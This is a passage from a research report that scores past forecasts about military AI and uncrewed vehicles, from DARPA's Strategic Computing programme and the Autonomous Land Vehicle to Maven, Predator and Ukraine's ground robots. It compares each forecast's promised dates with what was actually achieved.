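Kahn compared research to Lewis and Clark's expedition across North America in 1804–06, which nobody would have needed to send if the explorers could have said in advance what they would find. He was confident that more money would lead to important military machines, but not about which ones or when. In his first draft, in September 1982, he expected only one or two specific applications to get properly under way in a six-year programme.

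When Kahn went into hospital for an operation in September 1983, Cooper asked Lynn Conway, a chip-design pioneer who had just joined DARPA, to rewrite the plan. Her team built it around the three applications. Kahn later supplied the dates by asking researchers how far their fields could get in five or ten years with enough money. DARPA told the researchers to be ambitious but realistic. Kahn insisted that the plan name no author.

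So the dates began as experts' guesses that assumed generous funding, and DARPA then used them as targets to win that funding. DARPA noted in the plan that the charts were not a fixed schedule. The dates still count as predictions by the rule used so far, because Congress funded the programme on the basis of them. But they are weaker evidence of how well people could predict the technology than Kahn's forecast of one or two applications, which he made before Cooper began selling the programme.

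Roland and Shiman also point out that the teams building the applications had to start designing before the technology they relied on existed. Any research they could count on to arrive on schedule was probably not very ambitious.

### Speech arrived on time and expert systems did not

Speech recognition did better than DARPA had planned. DARPA wanted a system by 1988 that could recognise sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary after adapting to each speaker. Carnegie Mellon University had one in 1987 that needed no adapting and was about 95 percent accurate. Good Science Project describes it as working in real time, but Roland and Shiman give a figure that seems to mean it ran ten times slower than that, so its speed is unclear. A 200-word system for noisy cockpits was due in 1989, and by 1987 Texas Instruments had put one on F-16 fighters for pilots to test. The last target was to recognise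 10,000 words from any speaker by 1992, and laboratories had reached it by the time the programme closed in 1993.

The method behind this was statistical. A program estimated from recordings how likely each sound was to belong to each unit of speech, then used counts of which words tend to follow which. "Right" and "write" sound the same, but the program could choose "right" after "turn" without a hand-written rule, because "turn right" is common and "turn write" is not.

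Progress in natural language was less clear. By 1986 naval staff could question a database in ordinary English with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words, and a program from New York University could process the Navy's reports of broken air compressors. Roland and Shiman judge that the work beat its milestones, which is fair for vocabulary and error rates. But DARPA's target for 1993 was "substantive understanding of streams of textual information", along with planning support for several users at once, and the air compressor program was far from that. Large language models, which learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text, reached the target around 2023.

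DARPA also badly underestimated the computing that language would take. It thought a billion operations a second would be enough. A present-day model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations for each word or part of a word it produces, so at ten a second it needs:

200 billion × 10 = 2 trillion operations a second

That is 2,000 times DARPA's estimate, but it is about the speed the programme's hardware researchers were aiming for. They wanted a computer that could do a trillion operations a second "by the end of a decade", which could mean 1990 or 1993. The Connection Machine, a parallel computer that DARPA had backed, sustained 2 to 10 billion operations a second by 1988, and a computer at an American government laboratory passed a trillion in 1996.

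Expert systems fared worst. DARPA paid two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build a general tool that any specialist could fill with rules. Teknowledge's tool was late, and its attempt to join different programs together was too ambitious. IntelliCorp's researchers each solved part of the problem, but the parts did not fit together. Both companies went back to building systems for one customer at a time. Frederick Hayes-Roth, Teknowledge's head of research, wrote in 1987 that the goal was 10,000 rules or more, a third of the original figure. By 1992 he made no prediction of speed.

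*Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies*, a 1984 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had anticipated the difficulty. It compared a laboratory demonstration, with 100 rules and a day to respond, to a life-or-death decision, which might need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. It warned that writing the rules might cost more than everything else combined. Computers became fast enough within a few years, but the rules still had to come from experts, many of whom could not say exactly how they reached their decisions.

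Budget cuts, which some participants blamed, do little to explain the failure, because they fell mostly on new computer designs, and that work did well. DARPA had planned to spend $150 million in 1986 but had about $104 million it could freely use. Between January and August 1986, the budget for new computer designs fell from nearly $40 million to under $25 million. The AI budget fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million and rose again the next year.

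### The Pilot's Associate

The Pilot's Associate was to act as an extra crew member. Its design, settled in early studies, had five expert systems, one each for planning the mission, monitoring the aircraft, assessing the situation outside it, proposing tactics and communicating with the pilot. DARPA expected that monitoring the basic flight systems alone could take several thousand rules. The speech recogniser had to work in noise of up to 115 decibels, through a face mask, while the pilot's voice changed under stress.

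In 1986 DARPA gave $13.2 million to a team under Lockheed and $8.8 million to a smaller team under McDonnell Aircraft. Both companies shared the cost because they hoped the experience would help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. The system identified and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight, so it ran six times slower than real time. The engineers were not worried, because they correctly expected much faster computers by about 1990.

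The Air Force was pleased and hoped to have a version in aircraft within three years. A second demonstration, in November 1989, showed that the system could reason from imperfect sensor data. But by about 1991 it was clear that the project would not be finished, and no fighter ever carried the system.

The difficulty of making five expert systems work as one explains the outcome better than the two main technical risks the team saw at the outset, computing power and speech in a noisy cockpit. Researchers made good progress on both of those problems. The systems could give conflicting advice, for instance if the tactics planner recommended turning towards an enemy while the mission planner recommended saving fuel, and a pilot in combat has no time to resolve such conflicts. Good Science Project lists lessons about coordinating several expert systems among the most useful results of Lockheed's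 work. The end of the Cold War can't have helped. Lockheed won the fighter contract in April 1991, which also removed one reason the companies had for sharing the cost.

The Army flew a version for helicopters in the late 1990s but did not put it into service. Narrower aids eventually did parts of the job. The Eurofighter Typhoon has accepted spoken commands for minor functions since the mid-2000s, and the F-35, which entered service in 2015, merges data from its sensors into one picture for the pilot. Since 2014 American F-16s have had a system that takes over the controls if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then hands them back. It has saved more than ten pilots. The system has only this one function and acts for a few seconds, often when the pilot is unconscious, so there is no conflicting advice to sort out.

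### Naval battle management

DARPA described the naval application as a computer that would monitor the area around a carrier group, rank the enemy's likely intentions, propose responses, simulate each one, then write the operation plan and send it out. The system would need about 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second. The Navy ended up with two much smaller projects, one ashore and one at sea.

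The project ashore was at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor. Engineers set up a test bed in a room near the operations centre and fed it the same live data the staff received, but isolated it so that a mistake could not affect real ships. Experienced officers used it and told the builders what was wrong. The first expert system, installed in June 1986, monitored which ships were ready for duty and helped staff assign them. By 1987 the Navy was using it routinely, and it did in 90 minutes what had taken the staff about 15 hours.

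That is a tenfold improvement, measured on real work, and the best result that any of the programme's applications achieved. The task was easier than most of what DARPA had described. The system reasoned about the Navy's own ships, which were not trying to deceive it and on which the Navy had good information, and a wait of 90 minutes was acceptable. Four more expert systems were planned for Pearl Harbor, to compare American and enemy forces, simulate campaigns, write operation plans and devise strategy. Work on the first began nearly a year late, and work on the others had not started by the end of 1987.

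The project at sea put an expert system for spotting threats aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson* in 1986. The Navy found the system useful even though it could not keep up with events. Its builders at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances and did not want them, so the Navy removed the secret data each time it sent the program back. The researchers improved the program by guessing at the missing data.

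Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon, one of the founders of AI, worked on an earlier system for running an aircraft carrier. A colleague who had urged him to apply his research asked how much AI was in it. Newell said "none", because in his view anything already in use was no longer AI. A sceptic could use that definition to dismiss any success, so the fair test is whether the machine did the job that DARPA had described, whatever the technique is now called.

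### Critics outside and inside DARPA

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group founded in California in the early 1980s, published the best-known critique. In a 1984 assessment of the plan, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, may act wrongly in situations their designers did not anticipate. Because such situations are normal in battle, where DARPA proposed to use AI, they thought the plan would create a false sense of security. They opposed using AI for decisions with potentially devastating consequences, above all nuclear ones.

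The group was right about expert systems. A rule covers only what its author thought of, and the hope that soldiers would add rules during a battle was not realized. The same limit still applies to today's systems, although they fail less often and handle many situations that nobody planned for. The group also warned that DARPA's land vehicle, which the agency presented as a scout, would lead to weapons. In the summer of 1986 DARPA added a "smart weapons" project for pilotless aircraft that would fly into enemy territory and bomb targets by themselves. The feared automation of nuclear decisions has not happened, at least openly. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

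Many critics also suspected that Strategic Computing's real purpose was to serve Reagan's missile-defence programme. They exaggerated, but the missile-defence office did eventually put $209 million into DARPA's work on computer designs.

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, was the harshest critic on technical grounds. He thought AI was possible in principle, but that its methods did not scale up and a crash programme could not make up for a missing idea. He compared such a programme to trying to row to the moon, where adding rowers does not help. At one review he told Carnegie Mellon's researchers that he saw no new ideas in three years of work. This was unkind to the speech group, though he later raised funding for speech research. He cut expert systems and started small programmes in machine learning and in neural networks, which learn from examples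 and now underlie nearly all AI.

Schwartz was right that the field needed a different approach, and he modestly backed the right one. He was less accurate about where it would lead, writing in 1987 that it might be necessary to develop a fairly large number of specialised systems, each imitating a particular kind of reasoning. That described the next 30 years well, but since about 2020 single models have handled a very wide range of tasks.

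### Did DART repay thirty years of AI spending?

The most famous claim for military AI in this period concerns the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), a program that was not in the 1983 plan. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American planners had to move half a million troops and their equipment to the Gulf. DARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory quickly built DART, and planners were using it by 1991. It let them edit a transport plan covering tens of thousands of people, vehicles and loads, then test whether everything could arrive on time. Revisions that had taken days or weeks now took hours.

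Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, is the usual source for the claim that DART paid back all of the agency's spending on AI over 30 years. In one version this took a few months and in another until 1995, but neither includes a calculation.

DARPA's spending on AI over thirty years probably totaled several hundred million dollars. Its computing office budgeted $47 million for AI and robotics in 1987 and less than $31 million in 1989. Thirty years at the 1987 rate would come to $1.4 billion, but budgets in the 1960s and 1970s were much smaller. The Gulf War cost about $61 billion, and moving the force was a large expense, so DART could conceivably have saved as much as DARPA had spent. But much of the force had already moved when DART arrived, so it would have had to cut a substantial part of the remaining cost of the move.

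Planners seem to have valued DART mostly for its good database, clear display and fast simulation. Only some of that came out of AI research, so it would be too generous to credit AI with all the savings, which nobody has added up. DART was a success, but the claim about repayment is probably an exaggeration.

The Defense Science Board deserves more credit here than DARPA. In 1984 its task force listed logistics management among the seven military uses of AI with the highest payoff. The members said they could not agree on when any of these uses would be ready.

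### Maven and the language models

For about 25 years after DART, military decision aids improved slowly and mostly without AI. That changed with Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017, at first to pick out vehicles and people in drone video. Google helped until its employees protested in 2018. The software company Palantir makes the present version, the Maven Smart System. It puts satellite images, drone video and other reports on one map, marks possible targets and helps officers pair each with a weapon.

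In February 2024 American forces used Maven to help choose targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, a US Central Command official told Bloomberg. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps estimated that with Maven about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to a Georgetown University study. The corps was comparing exercises with a real war, so the saving is probably much overstated, but even a tenth of it would be large. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers identified tanks correctly about 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, with Maven falling below 30 percent in snow, a drop consistent with what Ornstein and his colleagues expected.

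Language models added the other half of what DARPA had wanted, a computer that reads reports and proposes plans in ordinary English. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In one Air Force experiment that year, software produced ten plans in about ten seconds, while human planners took about 16 minutes to write three. An officer involved said that not all of the software's plans were workable.

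The war with Iran in 2026 was the first large test. The *Washington Post* reported in March that Maven, using Anthropic's Claude model, had suggested and ranked targets for the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, confirmed that his staff used AI tools to sift data and said that people made the final decisions about what to strike.

As DARPA forecast, computers have helped commanders rather than replaced them, but human approval can become a formality. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that Lavender was only a database that analysts consulted. If the report is accurate, officers still formally approved the strikes, but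 the software did much of their job.

Language models differ from the expert systems DARPA promised, which could list the rules behind their advice. A language model's explanation can be convincing but may not match the process that produced its answer. However, an officer can describe a new enemy tactic to the model in a sentence and ask for a revised plan, which comes close to what DARPA wanted after the radar lost its four aircraft.

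### What the whole programme achieved

DARPA ended Strategic Computing on 30 June 1993, after spending just over $1.0 billion. According to Roland and Shiman, few people noticed. They say the main failure was in connecting the parts, which often worked but did not combine into the intelligent machines that were the plan's final goal.

The programme mattered most for helping to show a doubtful industry that computers with very large numbers of processors could work. By 1988 it had also helped about 100 people earn doctorates in computer science. Neural networks now run on massively parallel chips, but the connection between DARPA's machines and these chips is indirect, since the video game market did much more to pay for the chips.

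### Scores

Components, applications and the whole programme get separate scores because they did so differently.

| Forecast | Date given | Timing | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Components** | | | |
| Speech recognition (1983) | 1988 to 1992 | 0.7 to 1.1 in tests; about 3.7 for cockpit speech in service | Helped people who kept the job, in minor ways |
| Computer doing a trillion operations a second (1983) | 1990 or 1993 | 1.9 or 1.3 (1996) | Mattered in a different job: scientific computing |
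| Understanding streams of text (1983) | 1993 | About 4 (2023) | Helped people who kept the job |
| General expert-system tool with 30,000 rules (1983) | 1993 | At least 4.3, rising | Changed little |
| **Applications** | | | |
| Kahn: one or two applications under way (1982) | About 1988 | 0.8 (1987) | Correct |
| Pilot's Associate in aircraft (Air Force, 1988) | About 1991 | At least 12.7; 35 years late | Changed little; narrower aids do parts of the job |
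| Naval battle management (1983) | 1993 | 0.4 for tracking ships' readiness (1987); about 4.1 for proposing targets in war (2024) | Helped people who kept the job, with smaller staffs |
| Defense Science Board: high payoff in logistics (1984) | None | No ratio; DART followed in 1991 | Correct |
| **Whole programme** | | | |
| Broad machine intelligence "during the coming decade" (1983) | 1993 | About 4 (2023) | Arrived by a different method |
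| **Critics** | | | |
| Ornstein and colleagues: AI fails in unforeseen situations (1984) | None | No ratio | Right about expert systems; still partly right |
| Schwartz: AI needs new ideas more than money (1987) | None | No ratio | Right about the ideas; wrong that many specialised systems would be needed |

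## Aircraft and ground vehicles without crews

Besides the aids for pilots and naval staffs, DARPA's 1983 plan had a third application, the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV), which would drive itself across country with nobody aboard. When work on it began, American forces had already flown thousands of missions with unmanned aircraft. Unmanned aircraft eventually became ordinary equipment, but the ALV did not.

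A vehicle without a crew can be remotely controlled or autonomous. A person elsewhere steers a remotely controlled vehicle and makes the decisions, so the vehicle only has to carry a camera and keep its radio link. An autonomous vehicle has to work out where it is, what lies ahead and how to respond. Most real systems combine the two, such as a drone whose autopilot holds it level while an operator looks for targets. Forecasters often failed to distinguish between remote control and autonomy, so this report scores them separately below.

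### From target drones to Aquila

On the day Japan surrendered in 1945, General Henry Arnold, who led the US Army Air Forces, said that the next war might be fought by "airplanes with no men in them at all". Pilots still flew the planes in the next war, which began in Korea five years later. The Air Force took crewless aircraft seriously only after 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane and put its pilot on trial.

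The Air Force fitted cameras to a small jet that had served as a practice target. Between 1964 and 1975 these drones, called Lightning Bugs, flew about 3,400 missions, mostly over China and North Vietnam. A transport aircraft released each one in the air, and it flew a preset route, though crew in the transport could steer it for part of the flight. At the end it opened a parachute, and a helicopter caught it on the way down. The Air Force lost more than 500 of them, about one for every six missions. The drones also drifted off course, so some photographed the wrong place.

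Two tests in 1971 encouraged people to expect much more from remotely piloted aircraft. In May a target drone that engineers had modified for tight turns outmanoeuvred a Navy Phantom in a mock dogfight. In December another drone hit a target with a guided missile. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research and a builder of model aircraft, was an influential supporter. Enthusiasts expected remotely piloted aircraft to take over attacks on air defences first and perhaps air combat later. Few gave a firm date, but they mostly talked about the 1980s. The Air Force instead disbanded its last reconnaissance drone unit in 1979.

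That year the Army began full development of Aquila, a propeller aircraft with a wingspan of about four metres. Aquila was to cross enemy lines, find targets with a television camera and point a laser at them to guide artillery shells. The Army expected development to take 43 months and cost $123 million, and 780 aircraft to cost another $440 million. But it had chosen the airframe for its small size, and wanted it to carry a jam-resistant radio link, equipment to locate targets precisely and, later, a night camera. In operational tests, Aquila met its mission requirements on only 7 of 105 flights.

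By 1987 the Army had spent more than $1 billion and expected to pay another $1.1 billion for 376 aircraft. The price of each had risen from about $0.6 million to $2.9 million, and the Army gave up the program.

Israel had meanwhile done well with simpler drones. In Lebanon in 1982, its drones located Syrian missile batteries, and Israeli jets then destroyed most of them. The US Navy bought an Israeli design, the Pioneer, and in 1991 Iraqi soldiers on an island off Kuwait tried to surrender to one.

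### What Predator had that Aquila lacked

Predator descended from a long-endurance drone that Abraham Karem, an engineer who had moved from Israel to California, built with DARPA's money in the 1980s. The Pentagon ordered it in January 1994 as a 30-month trial, and it was flying surveillance over Bosnia 18 months later, for a timing ratio of 0.6. The trial's requirements were much less demanding than those of Aquila's programme. Predator had to stay up for about a day, carry a camera and send back pictures, but it did not have to survive over a Soviet army.

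Five explanations compete for the delay between the hopes of 1971 and this success.

Navigation was an obstacle. A Lightning Bug estimated its position from its speed and heading, and the error grew with every mile. Predator used the Global Positioning System, which became fully operational in 1995.

Radio links also limited drones, because an ordinary link fails once the aircraft is over the horizon. The Predator avoided this problem with a satellite dish in its nose, and within a few years crews in Nevada were flying it over Afghanistan.

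Frequent crashes did not stop purchases of the Predator. A 2003 Pentagon study found about 32 serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours for the Predator and 334 for the Pioneer, compared with about 3 for the F-16. Commanders accepted the crashes because nobody was aboard and a Predator cost only a few million dollars.

Pilots also resisted pilotless aircraft. Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, said in 2008 that getting more surveillance aircraft to Iraq had been "like pulling teeth", and he recalled that the Air Force had refused in 1992 to share the cost of a pilotless aircraft. But this resistance cannot explain why Aquila failed in the Army, which had no fighter pilots to protect. It is also hard to reconcile with the 3,400 pilotless missions the Air Force flew in the 1960s and 1970s.

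Military need, together with navigation, probably had the most influence on when drones came into wide use. After Vietnam, satellites and crewed spy planes did most of the reconnaissance, and planners were preparing for a war in Germany, where Soviet forces would have shot down slow drones. In Bosnia, American commanders wanted to watch a few places for many hours without losing a pilot, and air defences were weak. Iraq and Afghanistan greatly increased this need. Pilots' resistance may have delayed adoption by several years after 1992, but it does not explain the two decades before.

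The Pentagon's own testers came close to underestimating Predator. In October 2001 they reported that it was neither operationally effective nor suitable, because it performed poorly in bad weather and located targets inaccurately. That month Predators began firing missiles in Afghanistan. The testers were right about the faults, but commanders who could watch a house all day did not much mind that the drone could not fly in icy weather.

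Predator was less automated than the Lightning Bug in one respect. The older drone followed a stored programme, while Predator succeeded by having a person control it through a better communications link. Its crews worked on the ground, and by the Air Force's count in about 2011, keeping one Predator overhead around the clock took some 168 people, including mechanics and analysts. The small drones later used in large numbers over Ukraine also relied on human control, at lower cost. Ukraine said it made about two million drones in 2024, nearly all of them for operators to fly by video.

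### How the Autonomous Land Vehicle saw and steered

An aircraft at 5,000 metres has almost nothing to hit, so an autopilot and a map position are enough to keep it safe, but a ground vehicle has to judge the ground every few metres. In 1983 DARPA imagined a scout vehicle that would drive up to 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 km/h, plan its own route from digital maps, correct the route using what its sensors detected, and identify targets on arrival.

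DARPA knew that this was far off. In one university experiment, a robot needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved down a corridor. To move at walking pace, it would have had to do the same computing in under a second, about a thousand times faster. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision would take 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful ordinary computers managed 30 to 40 million. The vehicle's computers also had to weigh less than 500 pounds and run on less than a kilowatt.

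The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the contract in August 1984 and put a fibreglass box, about three metres high, on an eight-wheeled chassis. Roland and Shiman describe the software in its first demonstration. On the road it worked roughly like this:

1. A colour video camera took a picture, and an image processor looked for the edges of the road.
2. The software calculated the road's centre points and placed them on a three-dimensional grid.
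3. A second program compared the result with the previous ones. If the new picture made no sense, or none arrived, the program could make up a substitute from stored data.
4. The same program drew a path along the centre of the road.
5. A third program compared the path with the vehicle's actual position and heading, which it got from a gyroscopic compass and the turning of the wheels, and worked out the correction.
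6. The vehicle turned as a tank does, by stopping the wheels on one side.

Engineers soon added a laser scanner that measured the distance to points up to 20 metres ahead. Leighty and Lane, two Army researchers, give the time needed to pick out the road as 1.75 seconds per picture, in *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (1985). At 10 km/h the vehicle covered:

2.8 metres a second × 1.75 seconds ≈ 4.9 metres

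before it had a new answer. At the 60 km/h that DARPA had in mind, it would have covered 29 metres, which is farther than the scanner could see.

The vehicle also had trouble finding the road. Its cameras worked differently from month to month as the light changed. Trucks tracked dirt onto the asphalt and hid its edges, and in autumn the low sun glittered on pebbles in the road surface. One road-finding program sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. Its replacement assumed flat ground, a third handled hills but failed on curves, and a fourth handled curves but ran too slowly. According to Time's *Over Hill, over Dale*, the $900,000 prototype mistook shadows for logs, wobbled near gates and got confused at intersections. FlightGlobal reported that its electronics needed dry ice to stay cool.

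### Twenty percent more

Clinton Kelly, a DARPA manager with a doctorate in engineering and a long-standing enthusiasm for robots, set the timetable. He and a colleague asked experienced vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. Kelly thought their answers far too conservative and, he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected strongly, and the two sides compromised on dates that Kelly still thought too easy and the researchers too hard.

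The resulting milestones are programme targets, which Kelly made ambitious on purpose. The targets below come from Leighty and Lane, and the results from Roland and Shiman and the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002).

| Year | Target | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2 km of paved road at up to 10 km/h | In May, 1 km at about 3.5 km/h; in November, 10 km/h on straight road, with a sharp curve and a turn-around |
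| 1986 | 5 km of road at up to 20 km/h, steering round fixed obstacles | 4 km at 10 km/h; engineers were still adding obstacle avoidance |
| 1987 | 5 km of open desert at up to 5 km/h | Several kilometres across country at 3.5 to 5 km/h; on the road, a top speed of 20 km/h, and 8 km/h round plastic bins |
| 1988 | 20 km through a road network at up to 20 km/h, using landmarks | Cancelled in April |
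| 1989 | 20 km of desert at up to 10 km/h, replanning when blocked | Not attempted |
| 1990 | 20 km of woodland, and 50 km of road at up to 50 km/h | Not attempted |

DARPA's 1983 plan set a road speed target of 80 km/h for 1990, according to the National Research Council, so the target had apparently fallen by 1985.

The vehicle met its first target, reached the second a year late and roughly met the third, which looks like a good record for three years. Its cross-country runs were the first time anyone had deliberately sent a robot vehicle off the road. But the engineers chose routes with no obstacles too small for the sensors to detect, and the sensors could reliably detect only obstacles at least two to three feet high. The vehicle completed about three quarters of its runs. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h, two to three times as fast as the vehicle.

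DARPA's claim about the first demonstration was also exaggerated. The agency said the ALV had driven 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. A Japanese laboratory's vehicle had reached 30 km/h in 1977, using special hardware to track white lines, and by 1987 a German university's car was driving at 100 km/h on the autobahn. Neither vehicle could have left a marked road, and the German car did not look for obstacles, so DARPA could fairly have claimed that the ALV was the fastest at a harder task.

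The researchers were more accurate than Kelly about the later years. The demonstrations also took time away from developing better technology. In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, engineers ran more than 400 tests, and universities that had expected to try out new software on the vehicle rarely got access to it. On 6 November 1987, the day after a successful demonstration, a review panel came to the test site near Denver. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised the engineers but called the programme "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed. In April 1988, days after Kelly left, DARPA cancelled the programme. The first phase had cost a little over $13 million.

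### What the Army wanted instead

Roland and Shiman partly blame the Army for the outcome, because it had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle and showed little interest in one. One officer complained that the ALV was huge, slow and painted white, so the enemy could hardly miss it. He had misunderstood the purpose of the ALV, which was an experiment, but the Army would have been the customer for any combat vehicle that came out of it.

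Leighty and Lane, writing from inside the Army, describe strong interest in robots. The two accounts fit together because the Army's schools were asking for a different machine. The infantry school wanted a platform that a soldier with a control box could drive into position and use to fire a missile at a tank. The armour school preferred autonomy but would accept, in the near term, a vehicle that needed only occasional steering. The Army therefore planned to start with remote control and add autonomy as DARPA produced it. Under the plan, one driver and one commander would handle a whole platoon of robots by 1989 or 1990, and from 1991 robots would join a new family of armoured vehicles, which the Army never built. The planned versions included robots for reconnaissance, mine clearing, refuelling, rearming and attacking tanks, and a decoy.

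Leighty and Lane also identified the main risk as communications, which they called the "weak link" of a remotely controlled vehicle. Almost nobody was working on the problem.

A committee of the National Research Council had also advised the Army to start small. In its 1983 study of robotics and artificial intelligence, the committee gave priority to an automatic loader for tank guns, a robot sentry and software to help mechanics diagnose faults. Soviet tanks had used automatic loaders since the 1960s, but a soldier still loads the gun on the American Abrams tank. Diagnostic software became common, while robot sentries appeared only many years later and in small numbers.

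### From the ALV to the Grand Challenges

The vision research continued on cheaper vehicles. Carnegie Mellon had built its own, a Chevrolet van that carried computers, sensors and graduate students, partly because its researchers could not get enough time on the ALV. A program called ALVINN then replaced the road-finding rules that engineers had written and adjusted for each kind of road with a small neural network that learned to steer from examples of a person driving. By 1991 ALVINN was driving at over 80 km/h, which matched the higher version of the 1990 target a year late, though only for road speed.

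A second Pentagon programme, Demo II, ran from 1992 to 1998 with the Army's full backing. Its predecessor, Demo I, had focused mostly on remote control. Demo II's vehicles reached 44 miles an hour (71 km/h) on paved roads and about 11 km/h across grassland with obstacles at least a metre high, so they met the ALV's 1989 off-road speed around 1996. They used about 4 billion instructions a second, less than half the low end of DARPA's 1983 estimate. At least for following a road, a better method had reduced the computing needed.

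But small rocks, ditches, fences, mud and darkness remained difficult or untested. The National Research Council concluded from these decades that what a robot can do depends mainly on what it can see, and much less on how well it can plan. DARPA's emphasis in 1983 was nearly the reverse, on expert systems that would reason about the route.

In 2004 DARPA offered a $1 million prize for a driverless race across the Mojave Desert. The *Rules* stated that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could get over or round every obstruction. Fifteen vehicles started the 142-mile course, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, went a little over seven miles. The Carnegie Mellon team's leader, William Whittaker, ran the laboratory that had converted the Chevrolet van. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Stanford University's vehicle won in just under seven hours, averaging about 19 mph.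 A city race followed in 2007. Several leading engineers then went to the Google project that became Waymo.

The 2005 race came closest to meeting the ALV's last milestone. It took place 22 years after the plan was made, 3.1 times the plan's seven-year horizon, and the vehicles drove only on desert tracks that the organisers had marked out with satellite coordinates.

### One third by 2010, one third by 2015

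DARPA held the races partly because of a law. In October 2000 Congress, at the urging of Senator John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, set goals for the armed forces. One third of deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind the front, were to be unmanned by 2010, and one third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. These were programme targets for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" and did not require autonomy.

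In 2010 none of America's deep-strike aircraft were unmanned. An experimental unmanned jet had dropped a bomb in tests in 2004, but the Pentagon cancelled the programme behind it in 2006. By early 2012 unmanned aircraft made up about 31 percent of all American military aircraft, up from 5 percent in 2005, but most of them were Ravens, small aircraft that a soldier throws by hand. The larger Reaper, the Predator's successor, carried bombs but could not survive long near serious air defences. In the spring of 2025 Yemen's Houthi forces shot down about seven Reapers in six weeks.

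The United States still used crewed aircraft for deep strike in June 2025, when seven B-2 bombers hit Iran's nuclear sites. Two prototypes of an uncrewed jet meant to accompany crewed fighters first flew in August and October 2025. American forces fired cheap one-way attack drones at Iran in 2026, but counting those as unmanned deep-strike aircraft would mean also counting the cruise missiles that the United States already had in 2000, which would make the goal meaningless.

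The share of ground combat vehicles without crews in 2015 was also zero. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan had used thousands of small remotely controlled robots, mostly to inspect and destroy bombs, and these saved lives. In 2007 the Army sent three robots armed with machine guns to Iraq, but they never fired in combat. The driverless combat vehicles that Congress had in mind were part of Future Combat Systems, a programme to build a networked army. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2009.

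Later targets were smaller but also slipped. Breaking Defense's *Army Wants 70 Self-Driving Supply Trucks By 2020* describes convoys in which a soldier would drive the first truck and up to nine others would follow by themselves. The companies involved, Oshkosh and Robotic Research, said they could remove the last driver as well. Breaking Defense attributed the limits more to Army tactics and culture than to the technology, and said a convoy with no crew might follow as early as 2022. Soldiers tried the trucks, but driverless convoys did not become regular equipment. The companies' confidence also deserves some doubt. An Army engineer told Breaking Defense (2019) that a robot that got truly stuck, as some did, would call for a human to take over, which is reasonable on a test range but would be awkward in an ambush.

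In 2025 the Army also stopped its programme for a robotic combat vehicle, soon after choosing a design.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine adopted ground robots because its supply routes had become deadly. The typical machine is a low cart on tracks or wheels that carries ammunition, food and water to forward positions and sometimes brings back a wounded soldier. Other robots lay mines, drive explosives into a building or carry a machine gun.

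In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using ground robots and aerial drones, with no infantry in the first assault. In late 2025 one Ukrainian corps said robots were carrying up to 90 percent of the supplies for part of the front near Pokrovsk. President Zelensky said in April 2026 that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, about 240 a day. Even if Ukraine overcounted, that is by far the largest use of ground robots in any war.

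Ground vehicles are also mostly remote-controlled. An operator in a shelter steers by video, and a second crew often flies a drone overhead to show the road. Some machines can follow a stored route or back up along their own track when the signal drops. The communications link, which was weak in 1985, improved largely because civilian satellite internet became cheap and small enough to bolt onto a cart. The robots still get stuck in mud, and drones destroy many of them.

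These carts do much of what the Army's schools asked for in 1985, including resupply, mine clearing and firing at the enemy under a soldier's control. No army has replaced a third of its tanks and infantry carriers with robots, which was Congress's goal in 2000. Ukraine's robots mainly spare people from carrying loads or driving trucks. A robot sent to hold a position can delay an attack, but it cannot search a cellar or repair itself.

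Full autonomy off the road is still a research problem. DARPA's RACER programme is trying to make vehicles drive themselves over rough ground at speeds useful to troops. Its manager, Stuart Young, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that the barrier was processing information about the terrain fast enough. The ALV's engineers had the same trouble in 1985. According to a U.S. Army article looking back at the 1988 work, the Corps of Engineers now has many "remotely operated vehicles" on land, on water and in the air. That is a fair description of nearly all the uncrewed vehicles soldiers use.

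### Scores

Unfinished waits again run to 2026.

| Forecast | Date given | Remote control | Autonomy | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted strike aircraft (about 1971) | The 1980s | 1.7 to 3.3 (2001) | Not forecast | Replaced some pilots, with large crews on the ground |
| Aquila (1979) | 1983 | Never; about 6 for a later drone with a similar job (2002) | Not forecast | Changed little |
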